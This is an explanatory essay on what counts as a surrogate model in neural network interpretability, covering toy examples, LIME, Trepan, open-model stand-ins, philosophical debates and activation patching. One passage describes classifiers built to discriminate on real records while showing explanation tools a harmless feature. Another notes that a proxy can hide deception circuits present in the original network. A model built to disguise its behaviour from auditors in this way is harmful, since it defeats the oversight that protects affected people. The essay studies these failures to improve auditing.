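# What counts as a surrogate model in neural network interpretability

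## What is a surrogate model a surrogate for?

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A large network contains billions of numbers, and nobody can tell how it works by reading them. So researchers often build a simpler model that behaves like the network, study it, and apply the conclusions to the network. The simpler model is called a *surrogate model*, and the network it stands in for is the *original network*. Other methods study the original network directly, for example by recording the values inside it while it runs, or by changing one of them and observing the output.

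Many common tools fall between these two approaches. They contain a model fitted to the network's internal values, but researchers may use that model only to examine the network, not to replace it. Whether such a tool counts as a surrogate matters because a surrogate can misrepresent the network it stands in for. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve loans, and an auditor builds a small decision tree that gives nearly the same verdicts. Even if the tree ignores the applicant's postcode, the network may still use it.

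### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An *activation* is the vector (list of numbers) that the network computes at a given layer for each input. A list of 1,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so researchers talk about *directions* in an activation. A *projection* keeps only the part of an activation that lies along a few chosen directions.

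Most current language models are *transformers*. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts.

The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices and so obtains a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To decide where a position should look, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position it may look at. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, and a fourth matrix maps the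 result back to the original size. In symbols, with one row of X for each position, the head computes

softmax(XW_Q (XW_K)ᵀ) XW_V W_O.

The second part, the multilayer perceptron or *MLP*, works on each position separately. It computes σ(XW₁)W₂ by multiplying X by the matrix W₁, applying a simple function σ to each resulting number, and multiplying by a second matrix, W₂. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

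Attention and MLP do not overwrite the vector they receive. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the *residual stream*. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the state after L layers as

h_L = h₀ + Σ (a_l + m_l), summed over the layers l = 1 to L,

where h₀ is the embedding and a_l and m_l are the outputs of attention and MLP at layer l. At the end, the network scores every possible next token by a dot product between the final state and a weight vector belonging to that token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The additive design is convenient for anyone who wants to experiment. A researcher can cut out one term of the sum, splice in something else, and let the remaining layers run with their weights untouched.

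### A network whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a large transformer, so it is a poor place to learn what a surrogate can get wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal research note, uses a far smaller network. For a single input number it is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is an MLP with one input, two hidden units and one output. For the input 0.7, the hidden activations are (0.7, 0) and the output is 0.7. For −0.7, the hidden activations are (0, 0.7) and the output is also 0.7. One hidden unit passes on positive inputs, the other flips the sign of negative inputs, and the output adds the two, so the network computes the absolute value |x| exactly for every input. This describes the network completely, so anyone can check a claim about it by hand.

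*Fitting* a model means choosing a family of candidates with adjustable numbers, a set of data and a measure of error, then adjusting the numbers to minimize the error on the data. Each choice affects the result. For example, changing only the data can produce a very different surrogate for the |x| network. The best straight-line fit to the network's outputs is ŷ = x for inputs between 0 and 1, where it makes no error, but it is the flat line ŷ = 1/2 for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.

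The usual score for a fit is its *explained variance*. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the formula for a model that tries to rebuild an activation h and returns ĥ:

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here E means the average over a set of inputs, ‖·‖² is squared distance, and h̄ is the mean activation over that set. The denominator is the error of a model that ignores its input and always returns the mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than the mean scores 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same ratio for one quantity at a time and call it R². The score can fall below zero. The line ŷ = x explains all the variance of |x| between 0 and 1, but it scores −15 between −1 and 0, where it returns, for example, −0.7 instead of 0.7. Those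 inputs are *out of distribution* for the line, meaning they differ in kind from the inputs used to fit it.

A surrogate can score well on reconstruction and still leave out what the network's output depends on. Take the two hidden units of the |x| network, call their values h₁ and h₂, and spread the inputs evenly between −1 and 1. The difference h₁ − h₂ equals x, and the sum h₁ + h₂ equals |x|. The direction of the difference carries 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the direction of the sum carries the other 20. If the surrogate can keep only one direction, keeping the difference gives the best score. But the output depends only on the sum, so feeding the reconstruction (1/4 + x/2, 1/4 − x/2) to the output layer gives 1/2 for every input. Everything the output depends on is in the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activations that the fitted model left out. More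 generally, Shi and colleagues note that squared error weights a direction by its variance, which "can differ from its effect on model behavior".

A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match the original network's on stated inputs. *Faithful to What?* (2025) distinguishes this from being right about the world, defining fidelity as agreement "with a learned model's outputs rather than alignment with the data-generating signal". If the bank's network makes a mistake about a certain kind of applicant, a surrogate with high fidelity makes the same mistake.

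*Mechanistic faithfulness* asks for more, namely that the surrogate reach its outputs by the same internal steps. Olah compares the problem to sorting: many different algorithms put a list in order, and the ordered list does not reveal which of them did it. The |x| network has a rival of this sort. Consider the formula

y = 2·ReLU(x) − x.

At 0.7 the surrogate gives 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, and at −0.7 it gives 0 + 0.7 = 0.7. It equals |x| everywhere, so its fidelity is perfect and comparing outputs cannot distinguish it from the original. But the original has two hidden units, while the surrogate has only one, which does not respond to negative numbers.

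An *intervention*, which changes an internal value during the run, does separate them. With its first unit set to zero, the original outputs 0 for an input of 0.7. With its only unit set to zero, the rival outputs −0.7 for the same input. The original cannot produce a negative number whichever units are switched off, because it only adds numbers that are zero or greater. Shi and colleagues build this kind of test into their scale of claims about a network's features. On that scale, "functional substitution" means that the network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces the activation. Mechanistic faithfulness ranks higher because it requires the account to predict "internal and behavioral counterfactuals it was not fitted to".

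### Rival definitions

In engineering, the word "surrogate" has a settled meaning. A wing designer who wants to compare thousands of shapes cannot wait hours for each airflow simulation, so the designer simulates a modest number of shapes, fits a fast model to the results, and searches that model. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) define a surrogate as "a data-driven emulator that approximates the input-output mapping of a simulation". Surrogates of this kind are built for speed and don't have to be readable. Often they are not, and Palar and colleagues warn that they "inherit and often exacerbate" the opacity of the simulations behind them. They also explicitly distinguish their usage from the "simplified interpretable proxy" of explainable machine learning.

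In that second field, surrogates are meant to be readable, and their speed hardly matters. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), a study of models that pool the predictions of many decision trees, defines a surrogate as "an interpretable prediction model that approximates a complex machine learning model". If the two are similar enough, the surrogate "can be interpreted in its place". *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the original as a teacher and the surrogate as, for example, a decision tree, a list of rules or a linear formula with few terms. It says a surrogate can belong to a different class of models from its teacher. Pruning, by contrast, produces a smaller network of the same class. The survey also notes that most surrogates need to agree with the teacher only on a finite set of cases. If all those cases are positive,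 the line ŷ = x is an excellent surrogate for the |x| network by that standard.

Both definitions consider only the original model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who study a model's internals use the vocabulary more loosely. Friedman and colleagues took small transformers and simplified the queries and keys in an attention layer, either by projecting them onto a few directions or by sorting them into clusters and using the centre of each cluster. They describe this as "essentially replacing the original model with a simplified proxy". The definition from explainable AI would hardly cover this proxy, because nobody trained a new model to imitate the outputs and the proxy is still a transformer with nearly all of its original machinery. Another of their proxies involves no fitting. It gives all of a head's attention to the key with the highest score, whereas the original divides attention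 among the keys. They wanted to know whether such proxies still match the original out of distribution.

The disagreement is sharpest over the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a model trained to rebuild an activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. A related model, the *transcoder*, predicts the output of a network component, such as an MLP, from the component's input. A cross-layer transcoder does this for the MLPs of several layers at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list both SAEs and cross-layer transcoders as "classic proxy models". Shi and colleagues separate them, placing SAEs in a family of methods that describe activations and transcoders among the "functional-replacement methods", for which they use the word "surrogate".

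A remark by Olah gives a reason for drawing the line there. A sparse autoencoder models what the network represents, while a transcoder models what it computes, and "when one models representation, much can be forgiven". He sees a dictionary of directions as a choice of coordinates, and awkward coordinates may make the computation hard to follow but do not replace it with a false one. Barez and colleagues also have a reason for their view, because a researcher can feed the activation that a sparse autoencoder outputs back into the network. This is the operation Shi and colleagues mean by functional substitution. So the two surveys differ partly over what a sparse autoencoder is and partly over how people use it.

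Chlenski and colleagues use the term for an open model, such as Llama or Qwen, that stands in for a closed one, the target. Companies keep the weights of many widely used language models secret, so outsiders can study only open models. Fidelity here is how well "a measurement in a surrogate model predicts a measurement in a target model". These surrogates need not be simple, since some have 70 billion parameters. Nobody fitted them to their targets, and surrogate and target were trained by different companies.

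*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, uses the term most broadly, counting every explanation of a network as a surrogate model. It describes surrogates as "simpler computational descriptions designed to answer chosen collections of causal queries". These include circuits (subgraphs of the network's components) and *linear probes* (small models that predict a named property from activations). In this framework, a researcher specifies an interpretability method by stating which questions the explanation must answer, how often each comes up, which forms of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors in the answers.

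This framework handles the |x| example well. The network 2·ReLU(x) − x perfectly explains the original if the questions concern only outputs, but fails if they include "what happens when the first unit is zero?" However, the framework makes every explanation a surrogate, so the term no longer distinguishes some explanations from others or warns readers about a particular one.

| Usage | What the surrogate or proxy stands in for | Did somebody fit it to the original? | Is it simpler than the original? |
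|---|---|---|---|
| Palar and colleagues | A costly simulation | Yes | Cheaper to run, often no easier to read |
| *Interpreting Random Forests* | A complex model's input-output behaviour | Yes | Yes, and readable by design |
| Friedman and colleagues | A network, by way of an altered copy | For projections and clusters; not for the hard choice of one key | In the altered part |
| Barez and colleagues | A network's internal activations and computations | Yes | Sparser |
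| Shi and colleagues | The function that one part of a network computes | Yes | Sparser |
| Chlenski and colleagues | A closed language model | No | Not necessarily |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | A network, for a chosen set of questions | Yes | Yes |

All of these usages involve studying one thing to learn about another, but they share no other property. Open language models used as surrogates need not be simpler than the original or fitted to it. A surrogate usually stands in for the whole original in engineering and explainable AI, but rarely does inside transformers. A definition based on only one column of the table would be arbitrary and would make half of the field's usage incorrect.

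### Three questions for any method

The definitions disagree on three questions that are more useful to ask separately: whether the method fits anything, whether the fitted thing runs in place of part of the network, and whether the resulting claim is about the fitted thing or the network.

Fitting matters because a fitted model depends on choices that are not part of the original network. The two straight lines above differ only because somebody chose different inputs. Reading an activation directly does not depend on such choices. At the input −0.7, the second unit of the |x| network has an activation of 0.7, whatever other inputs the researcher considers. But avoiding fitting does not guarantee a close match to the original. An open language model that nobody fitted to a closed one may resemble it less than a fitted surrogate would, and replacing fractional attention weights with a hard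 choice changes the network even though it uses no data.

The second question concerns use, which a tool's name does not settle because one fitted object can have several uses. For example, a researcher can observe the network through the direction h₁ − h₂, which accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, by computing this difference for a thousand inputs and plotting the results while the network runs undisturbed. The researcher can also replace part of the network's computation by rebuilding the activation from that direction alone and passing it to the output layer. It is a poor replacement, since the output is then 1/2 for every input. The auditor's decision tree is an extreme case, since it runs in place of the entire network while the auditor studies the tree.

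Neither answer determines what the resulting claim is about. "The difference between the two units equals x" is true of the original |x| network, even if somebody found the direction by fitting. "The output is the same for every input" is true only of the altered network. "No unit responds to negative numbers" is true of 2·ReLU(x) − x but false of the original, although both give the same output for every input.

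The sources disagree about when a claim about the surrogate also holds for the original model. *Interpreting Random Forests* treats high similarity between the two as enough. Šekrst and Geld object, in the case of language models whose parts researchers have replaced with transcoders, that an explanation derived from the replacement is "first of all, an explanation of that substitute model". They argue that matching outputs tests only behaviour, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave the same way. They are right about the logic, as the rival formula for |x| shows, but only experiments can show how often trained replacements match a model's outputs through a different mechanism.

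Engineers have run into the same confusion. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) stresses that the aim is to explain the underlying system, and notes that many methods explain the surrogate without distinguishing the two. Barez and colleagues point to a version with higher stakes. If a safety team searches a proxy for circuits that produce deception and finds none, the original network may still contain them.

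Anybody can answer the first two questions by reading a method's code and watching how a researcher uses it. Answering the third requires evidence about the original network. For the |x| network, that evidence is a line of arithmetic, because a person wrote its four weights by hand.

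## How does a simple model fitted to inputs and outputs explain a network?

Researchers can build the least disputed surrogates without access to a network's weights. They run the network on many inputs, record the outputs, and fit a readable model to the pairs, much as the auditor did with the bank's loan decisions. A *global* surrogate has to match the network on every input the network may receive, while a *local* one has to match it only near one input, such as a single applicant's file.

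### A tree for the whole network

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described Trepan, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case until it reaches a leaf, which gives the case a label. Ordinary tree-learning programs choose the tests using a fixed set of labelled examples. Each test splits the set, so the tests deep in the tree are based on very few examples. Trepan avoids this shortage because it can generate new cases and label them with the network.

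It starts by replacing the true labels of the training examples with the network's own verdicts. The tree is at first a single leaf. At each step the algorithm picks the leaf n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which tree and network agree. In other words, it works where many cases arrive and the tree still gets the network wrong. To choose a question for that leaf, it considers at least 1,000 cases and invents as many as it needs. An invented case must fit all the answers on the path to the leaf. Beyond that, each feature takes a random value, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the training data. A question can be compound, such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?" A leaf stops growing once the algorithm is confident that the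 network gives nearly all cases there the same verdict, and the whole tree stops at 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks and compared the trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the data. The figures are percentages of test cases.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Trepan tree accuracy | Trepan tree's agreement with the network |
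|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees outperformed the ordinary ones on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan's trees used 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's. So fitting a tree to a network's outputs can work better than fitting it directly to the network's training data.

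Oddly, the tree in the promoter row agreed with the true labels more often (87.6 per cent of cases) than with the network it was extracted from (85.7 per cent). The method of inventing cases also has a weakness. It sets each feature's value separately, so the bank's auditor could end up with the network's decision on an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of service at one employer.

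### A line for one prediction

Fifteen questions will not get far with a network that classifies photographs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on imitating the whole network and fitted a simple model around one input at a time. Their method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For an input x and a network f, it looks for the simple model g that minimizes

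L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The second term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity, for instance by ruling out models that use more than ten words. The first term measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over sampled inputs z.

This is ordinary squared error with a weight on each sample. The weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The weight is 1 for a sample identical to x, 0.37 at distance σ, and below 0.02 at distance 2σ. z′ is a readable description of z, such as a list of the words present, used because a person may not be able to interpret the numbers the network receives.

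To explain a text classifier's output for a message, LIME makes copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then selects a handful of words and fits a coefficient to each by least squares, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. These coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. One of the words with a large coefficient was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, almost all of them in the atheism class. A classifier trained on these posts was only 57.3 per cent accurate on web pages from outside the newsgroups.

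Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model really uses. They applied it to small classifiers of book and DVD reviews that anyone could read directly and that used at most ten words for any review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. This is better evidence than a fidelity score because it compares the explanation with a known mechanism, but it comes from the kind of simple model that least needs explaining.

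They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first alone and then with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image with the largest weights in a linear model. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The linear models work nothing like an image classifier, but they helped students recognize that this one might be using snow.

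### Three lines for one network

We can fit a line by hand to the small network that outputs |x|. If we weight all inputs in an interval equally and ignore those outside it, the slope of the best line is the covariance of x and |x| divided by the variance of x.

Between −1 and 1, the best line is the flat ŷ = 1/2 from earlier. On an interval of positive inputs, such as 0.3 to 0.7, it is ŷ = x. The interval from −0.2 to 0.4 includes the corner of the graph. On that interval, the mean of x is 0.1, the mean of |x| is 0.167 and the mean of their product is 0.0311, so the covariance is 0.0311 − 0.0167 = 0.0144. The variance of x is 0.03, so the slope is about 0.48 and the line is roughly ŷ = 0.12 + 0.48x.

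Each of these lines is the correct answer to its own fitting problem. But the network's slope is 1 at every positive input and −1 at every negative one, never 0.48. Someone who reads the slope as the importance of the input would conclude from the third line that x matters about half as much as it does, and from the flat line that x does not matter at all, even though the output depends only on x.

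LIME replaces the sharp edges of the interval with weights that fall off smoothly, but someone must still choose their width, σ. Suppose the samples lie evenly along the number line and the input to be explained is 0.5. The slope then equals the share of the total weight on positive inputs minus the share on negative ones, which is erf(0.5/σ), where erf is the error function. For the same network and input, the slope is 0.995 with σ = 0.25, 0.84 with σ = 0.5, 0.52 with σ = 1 and 0.28 with σ = 2.

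One safeguard is to report how well the line fits. *Faithful to What?* uses the explained variance of the best straight line and calls it the network's *linearity score*. The three lines score 0, 1 and 0.57. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest showing users an estimate of the fit, and anyone who saw a score of 0 would know not to rely on the flat line. But the right neighbourhood can't be chosen by score, because it depends on the question. A small neighbourhood suits an applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have secured the loan, but a regulator asking whether the bank's network uses income at all needs a large one, where a straight line may be the wrong kind of model.

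### When the samples are not real cases

The quality of the fit also depends on which inputs the method samples. For tables of personal records, LIME creates samples by adding random noise to every feature, and the results often look unlike any real record. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this to show how far a surrogate can mislead, by building classifiers that relied only on race or gender for real records but on a harmless feature for records that looked artificial. On data about reoffending, local crime rates and credit, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in 91 to 100 per cent of held-out cases, although the classifiers' predictions on the real records were identical to those of openly discriminatory ones. SHAP, a related method that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, did only a little better. A single harmless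 feature pushed race or gender out of first place in 84 to 100 per cent of cases.

Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but the result still matters for networks that are not built to deceive. LIME's linear model correctly described the disguised classifiers on the samples it was fitted to, but it was wrong about how they treat people because none of those samples was a real person's record. Ordinary networks are not designed to behave differently on artificial records, but their training does not determine their behaviour on such records either. Trepan's invented cases carry the same risk.

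### A good match to the network and a poor match to the world

Even if the samples are real and the surrogate closely matches the network, it may still be a bad guide to the quantity the network is meant to predict. *Faithful to What?* compares three models on a set of medical insurance costs: a neural network, a linear model fitted to the costs, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. The surrogate explained 92 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67 per cent of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87 per cent for the network and 78 per cent for the linear model fitted to the costs.

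The surrogate can come last despite closely copying the best model, because its errors can add to the network's. The network misses 13 per cent of the variance in costs, and the surrogate misses 8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. If both err in the same direction on the same patients, the surrogate can miss up to roughly 40 per cent of the variance in costs. It misses 33 per cent, which is within that range.

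A second experiment used house prices in California. The network and its surrogate were trained on districts in the middle 80 per cent of the income range. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network did in those districts, but better in the richest tenth. Its fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so the score did not reflect this reversal in accuracy.

This limits what the surrogate is good for, but it doesn't make the surrogate a faulty account of the network. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, separates how a surrogate represents a network from how the network represents the world. Fidelity concerns only the first. A surrogate of the insurance network can help show what the network does with a patient's age, but the linear model fitted to the data is the better source for the effect of age on costs.

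### Open models in place of closed ones

Chlenski and colleagues tested how well open language models can stand in for closed ones by comparing eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The companies behind the closed models, GPT and Gemini, reveal only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. For a yes-or-no question, these are enough to compute the *log-odds*, which is the log probability of one answer minus the log probability of the other. It measures which answer the model favors and how strongly.

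Their main test set, BoolQ, has 3,270 such questions, each with a passage of text. They compared log-odds between every pair of models, then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how far the log-odds moved, a distance they call the sentence's *attribution*. For open models they also compared internal values. They measured all agreement by r², the squared correlation, which is 1 when one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's.

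| Level | What Chlenski and colleagues compared | Median r² between models |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 |
| Attribution | Change in log-odds when a sentence is missing | 0.45 |
| Mechanism (open models only) | Average attention to each sentence | 0.90 |
| Mechanism (open models only) | Size of the change in the final activation when a sentence is missing | 0.84 |
| Mechanism (open models only) | How far that change points towards one answer or the other | 0.20 |

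Shuffled attributions gave 0.175 and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913, so an agreement of 0.45 is above chance but only partial. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the agreement to 0.17.

Attention is the internal signal that transfers best between models, and the models attended to nearly the same sentences. Yet one model's attention predicted another's attributions with an r² of 0.002, so attention is almost useless for finding which sentences another model's answer depends on. This should worry anyone who uses an open model to learn about a closed one.

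The gap between prediction and attribution is less clear than it looks in the table, because much of the agreement in prediction comes from both models answering the same questions correctly. If two models both answer most questions correctly, their log-odds fall into two clumps, one for questions whose answer is yes and one for no, and the clumps alone produce a high correlation. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each group. Prediction agreement fell to 0.50 among questions with the answer yes and 0.41 among the rest, while attribution agreement was 0.43 in both groups. When they kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attribution agreement was much higher than prediction agreement.

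An average also obscures the cases in which a surrogate works. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o, to pick the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of the questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen's choice was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for counting the words each sentence shared with the question and 29 per cent for guessing. On the other two thirds, Qwen's choice was right 47 per cent of the time. This split is useful because a researcher can tell from Qwen alone which group a question belongs to. However, the test needs log-odds from the target model, so the researchers left out the GPT-5 and Claude families, whose makers do not release them.

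### Can a false model explain?

All these surrogates differ from the original model somewhere. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read instead of relying on surrogates. Rudin argues that "Explanations must be wrong" because if a surrogate matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If a surrogate is right in nine cases out of ten, a user who cannot tell which case is wrong cannot trust it in any of them.

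The first step holds for global surrogates but not for local ones. The line ŷ = x matches the |x| network exactly between 0.3 and 0.7 but cannot replace it at −0.7. The second step depends on whether the user knows where the errors are. If nine inputs in ten are positive, the line is right nine times in ten, and anyone who knows that it fails on negative inputs can rely on it for the rest. A person with access to the network can also run both models on the same input and see whether they agree. A defendant or a loan applicant usually has no such access, so in the settings that concern Rudin the practical objection is stronger than the logical one.

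Rudin's other argument, that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features, is harder to answer. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. This model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so race in the linear model may be making up for a badly modelled effect of age or criminal history, both of which correlate with race. COMPAS itself may depend on race only through those correlations. A surrogate can also understate a feature's importance. LIME gave almost no weight to race in Slack and colleagues' classifiers, which used only race on real records. Rudin would call surrogates summaries of predictions, or trends, rather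 than explanations.

The philosopher Fleisher replied in 2022 that many scientific models explain phenomena despite being false. Sullivan illustrates this reply with the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. The false assumption is helpful because it shows what can be ignored. Fleisher argues that LIME also shows what can be ignored, by giving most features a weight of zero and leaving the few that made the difference.

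In the |x| network, for example, the second hidden unit is always at zero for inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, so the line ŷ = x can leave it out without causing any error on those inputs. The line explains well what the network does in that range, although it misrepresents the network as a whole.

The flat line ŷ = 1/2 is just as simple and leaves out just as much, but it explains nothing. Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what methods like LIME aim at, but not whether they achieve it. An idealization of this type is allowed to distort only what makes no difference, and Sullivan proposes ways to check this. One is to test whether the surrogate and the network give the same output for every input. Another is to remove the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant and see whether the network's output stays the same. The flat line fails both checks, because it gives x no weight, but changing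 x from 0.9 to 0 changes the network's output from 0.9 to 0. LIME and SHAP also fail the first check. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method reached just under 85 per cent agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had carried out the second check, but took results like those of Slack and colleagues as a sign that the methods would not reliably pass it. Physicists also know when the gas law breaks down, but a LIME explanation usually comes with no indication of where it stops holding.

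Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, agrees that local methods are too fragile and defends very simple global surrogates instead, such as short rule lists and small trees. He does not think these are idealizations in the scientific sense. Physicists hope to restore the detail that some idealizations leave out, but a surrogate with all its detail restored would be the network again. Other idealizations keep only the true causes of an event, whereas many different surrogates can match the same network equally well. Páez concludes that a surrogate is a tool that gives understanding if it enables people to use the network well and to infer correctly how it would respond to different inputs.

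His examples support this only in part. One is a surrogate, a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a large model of diabetes risk. In a test, users answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. The other two, as Páez describes them, were fitted to data, not to another model. In one, Jung and colleagues built a checklist for bail decisions from 165,000 cases. It used two features, age and previous failure to appear in court, and did as well as a complex model that used 64. That is a good reason to use the checklist, and so supports Rudin's position, but the checklist is an alternative to the complex model, not a surrogate for it.

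Páez points out that a surrogate, unlike a gas law, models another model. The network it models may have learned any correlation that helped it predict, so Páez infers that there is no known ground truth for surrogates to match. This is right as a warning about what surrogates can tell us about the world. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues similarly that interpretability methods aim mainly to explain what a model does, which need not explain the phenomenon it predicts. For example, the diabetes tree may show a patient that smoking less would change the model's prediction, but Páez grants that the tree lacks the causal information to show whether smoking less would also prevent diabetes.

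The inference fails as a claim about the network, because the network's own calculation is the ground truth and is far easier to examine than a gas. A researcher with the weights can hold any unit fixed and run the network again, which nobody can do with a molecule. That many surrogates fit equally well shows only that outputs on ordinary inputs are too little evidence to choose between them. The comparison with science is therefore a reason to hold surrogates to a higher standard. Physicists accept idealized gases partly because they cannot inspect every molecule, but an auditor with access to the bank's network does not have that limitation. If the auditor's tree ignores the postcode, the auditor can check whether the network does too by changing the postcode on a few thousand real applications, running the network again, and counting how many verdicts change.

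## What can be learned from the network without a stand-in?

An auditor can change the postcode on a loan application and run the bank's network again without using a surrogate. With access to the weights, the auditor can also change values inside the network. The simplest tools for this don't fit a model. They record what the network computes or run it with one value changed, but the researcher's choices still affect the result.

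### Reading, removing and patching

At the input −0.4, the two hidden units of the |x| network have activations 0 and 0.4, and the output is 0.4. Anyone who runs the network on this input gets the same three numbers. Reading activations is less informative in a large network, where a large activation may have no effect on a later layer, or another component may cancel it.

*Ablation* tests whether an activation affects the output by removing it, usually by setting it to zero, and running the rest of the network. For an input of −0.4, removing the first unit of the |x| network leaves the output at 0.4, while removing the second lowers it to 0. For an input of 0.4, the effects are reversed.

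*Activation patching* puts in a value from another run instead of a zero. The researcher runs the network on a base input and on a source input, and stores the activations from the second run. Then the researcher runs the base input again, overwrites one activation with its stored value, and lets the later layers continue from there. For a language model, the base might be "The capital of Italy is" and the source "The capital of France is", with the aim of finding the activations that move the answer from Rome to Paris. If m is the quantity measured at the output, then

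effect = (m(patched) − m(base)) / (m(source) − m(base)).

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means patching this one activation reproduced the whole difference between the two runs.

The *logit lens* reads the middle layers of a language model with the network's own output matrix. This is the matrix, W_U, that normally turns the final state of the residual stream into a score for every token. The logit lens applies it to the state h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

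softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)),

where "norm" is the rescaling that the network always applies before W_U. The result is a list of words for each layer, as if the network had stopped there and answered. This can work because every layer adds to the same running sum, but nothing forces a middle layer to write in the coordinates that the output matrix expects. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, found the logit lens useful in late layers and less reliable in early ones.

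The |x| network shows how such a reading can fail. Its output weights, (1, 1), give the correct answer of 0.4 when applied to the hidden activations (0, 0.4). Before the ReLU, the two units hold −0.4 and 0.4, and the same weights give 0. They give 0 at that point for every input, even though one of the units holds x itself. The logit lens involves no fitting, but it skips part of the network, so a claim about what the network "would answer" at layer 10 assumes that the skipped layers would not have changed the coordinates.

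### What the researcher still chooses

Researchers first choose which inputs to run. If they run only positive inputs, the second unit of the |x| network is always zero and ablating it has no effect, so the unit looks unnecessary.

The replacement value matters just as much. Some researchers replace an activation with its average, because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero there. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, each hidden unit averages 1/4. At −0.4, setting the first unit to this average raises the output from 0.4 to 0.65, and setting the second to it lowers the output to 0.25. The first unit now appears to matter more than the second, even though at −0.4 the first unit's activation is zero and the second produces the entire output.

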